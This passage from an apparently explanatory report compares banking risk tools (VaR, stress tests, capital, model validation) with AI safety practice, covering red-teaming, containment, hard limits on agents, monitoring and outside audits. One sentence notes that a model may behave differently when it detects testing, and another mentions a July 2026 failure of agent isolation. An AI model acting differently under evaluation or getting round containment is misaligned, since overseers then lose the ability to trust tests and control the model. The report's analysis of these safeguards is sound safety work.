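- The EU has postponed them to 1 January 2027. A document from the Council of the EU notes that the European Commission has now used its last power to delay them. The banking association AFME (2026) says that a multiplier will cancel out any resulting rise in capital until the end of 2029.
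- The UK will apply the rules for banks' own models from 1 January 2028, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*, and banks can keep their existing models until then.
- In the United States, regulators published new proposals for consultation on 19 March 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

Nearly two decades after the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks still use VaR to set their capital for market risk. The AI counterpart of expected shortfall is the CVaR training and testing described in earlier sections, which no regulator is known to require.

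### Stress tests and adversarial testing

A stress test estimates the losses from a specific disaster rather than starting with a probability distribution of losses. In the United States, the Federal Reserve describes a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and needs at least $4 billion to keep operating. If it would lose $7 billion in the recession, it would have only $3 billion left and would fail the test.

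The main criticism of stress tests is that they cover only scenarios somebody has imagined. A bank can pass all of them and then fail for a different reason. Supporters reply that the result does not depend on an estimated probability. The bank in the example fails the test whether the recession has a 5% chance of happening or a 0.05% chance, so errors in the probabilities that would badly distort a VaR or CVaR do not affect the result. This advantage is real but partial, because supervisors choose scenarios that are "severe but plausible", and judging what is plausible requires roughly estimating probability.

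Reverse stress testing partly addresses the criticism. It starts with a failure and works backwards to events that could cause it. If UBS had asked what could cost it $20 billion, one answer would have been a 40% fall in its $50 billion of super senior CDOs. UBS could have seen that the holding was large enough to cause the loss without predicting such a fall. Nagaraj and Lee think this method matters most for AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. For example, an operator could start with a leak of the whole customer database and look for every combination of permissions that would allow it.

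Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is the best-established AI counterpart of a stress test. People or other AI systems try to make a model fail before its developer releases it. Like a stress test, red-teaming doesn't require probabilities, since a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon is a problem even if users would rarely think of it. But unlike the recessions in a bank's stress test, attackers deliberately look for weaknesses the testers missed. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

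Nagaraj and Lee suggest a way to compare attacks without knowing how likely they are. They subtract the cost to the attacker from the expected harm and look for the attack with the highest result:

risk = max over attacks Q of { expected harm under Q − cost of Q }

A defender can compare attacks by subtracting the attacker's cost from the harm done. If one attack costs 10 and does harm of 100, and another costs 500 and does harm of 400, the results are 90 and −100, so the defender should worry about the first. Costs may be easier to estimate than probabilities, but they can fall quickly as attackers get better tools, and an attacker with a political motive may not care about them. The method also requires harm and cost to be in the same units.

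### Capital and hard limits

Capital protects a bank when the other safeguards fail. It is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so losses reduce it before they reach depositors. Under the Basel rules, capital of the highest quality must equal at least 4.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by their risk, and banks should hold a buffer of another 2.5%. A bank can use the buffer in bad times but must then limit dividends and bonuses. If a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has $7 billion of this capital, it can lose $2.5 billion before it falls below the minimum. Capital can absorb losses from any cause, including disasters that no scenario included.

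AI has no counterpart to capital held against losses, because money set aside for compensation cannot undo permanent harm. Nagaraj and Lee propose containment instead, which includes human review, restricted permissions and the ability to switch a system off. Unlike extra capital, extra containment has an uncertain effect. If one reviewer misses 10% of harmful payments, adding a second, equally accurate reviewer reduces this to 1% if the two make independent mistakes, but does not help if the same disguised payments deceive them both.

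Hard limits are more dependable. An agent with no access to a payment system cannot send money, even if an attacker persuades it to try. A limit outside the model also avoids the obstacle to firm guarantees that Touzet and colleagues describe, because engineers can inspect the payment system even if they cannot fully understand the agent.

Nagaraj and Lee also model a contest in which attackers and defenders both improve. Monitoring loses its value as attackers become more skilled, so the defender must keep investing in it, while removing a dangerous ability works against attackers of any skill. They find that companies acting separately spend too little on such prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other companies that an attack would have reached next. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on real attacks.

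Companies can already impose hard limits on their agents, though this makes the agents less useful. If an agent cannot pay invoices, for example, a person has to pay them. The limits can also fail to work as intended, as happened with OpenAI's attempt to keep its agents apart in July 2026.

### Model validation and outside audits

All these safeguards depend on somebody being able and willing to point out that a model is wrong. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on this, known as SR 11-7. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains a version for the smaller banks that the FDIC supervises. The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who have the technical competence to find faults, an incentive to look for them and enough influence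 to get them corrected. The guidance recommends separating these people from the model's developers, and warns that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 fit this warning. The bank adopted its faulty VaR model nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, but that guidance did not ensure that the model was validated effectively. Traders close to their limit had little reason to question the model's lower risk figure.

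The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of effective challenge but is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that banks must now sort out many of these risks themselves. Nagaraj and Lee's view that model-risk rules are the right framework for AI agents therefore goes further than current US guidance.

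Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large US money managers that disclosed their use of AI in regulatory filings, and only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. They also surveyed finance professionals, 88% of whom said they had no working governance framework for AI agents, but the respondents were volunteers on LinkedIn and may not be typical.

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent of independent validation is an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large frontier developers, but only from 2028. METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident shows that outsiders can do detailed work, although it came after the attack. Effective challenge requires incentives and influence as well as competence. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one that cannot delay a release may have little influence. A developer may also release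 several new models between annual audits.
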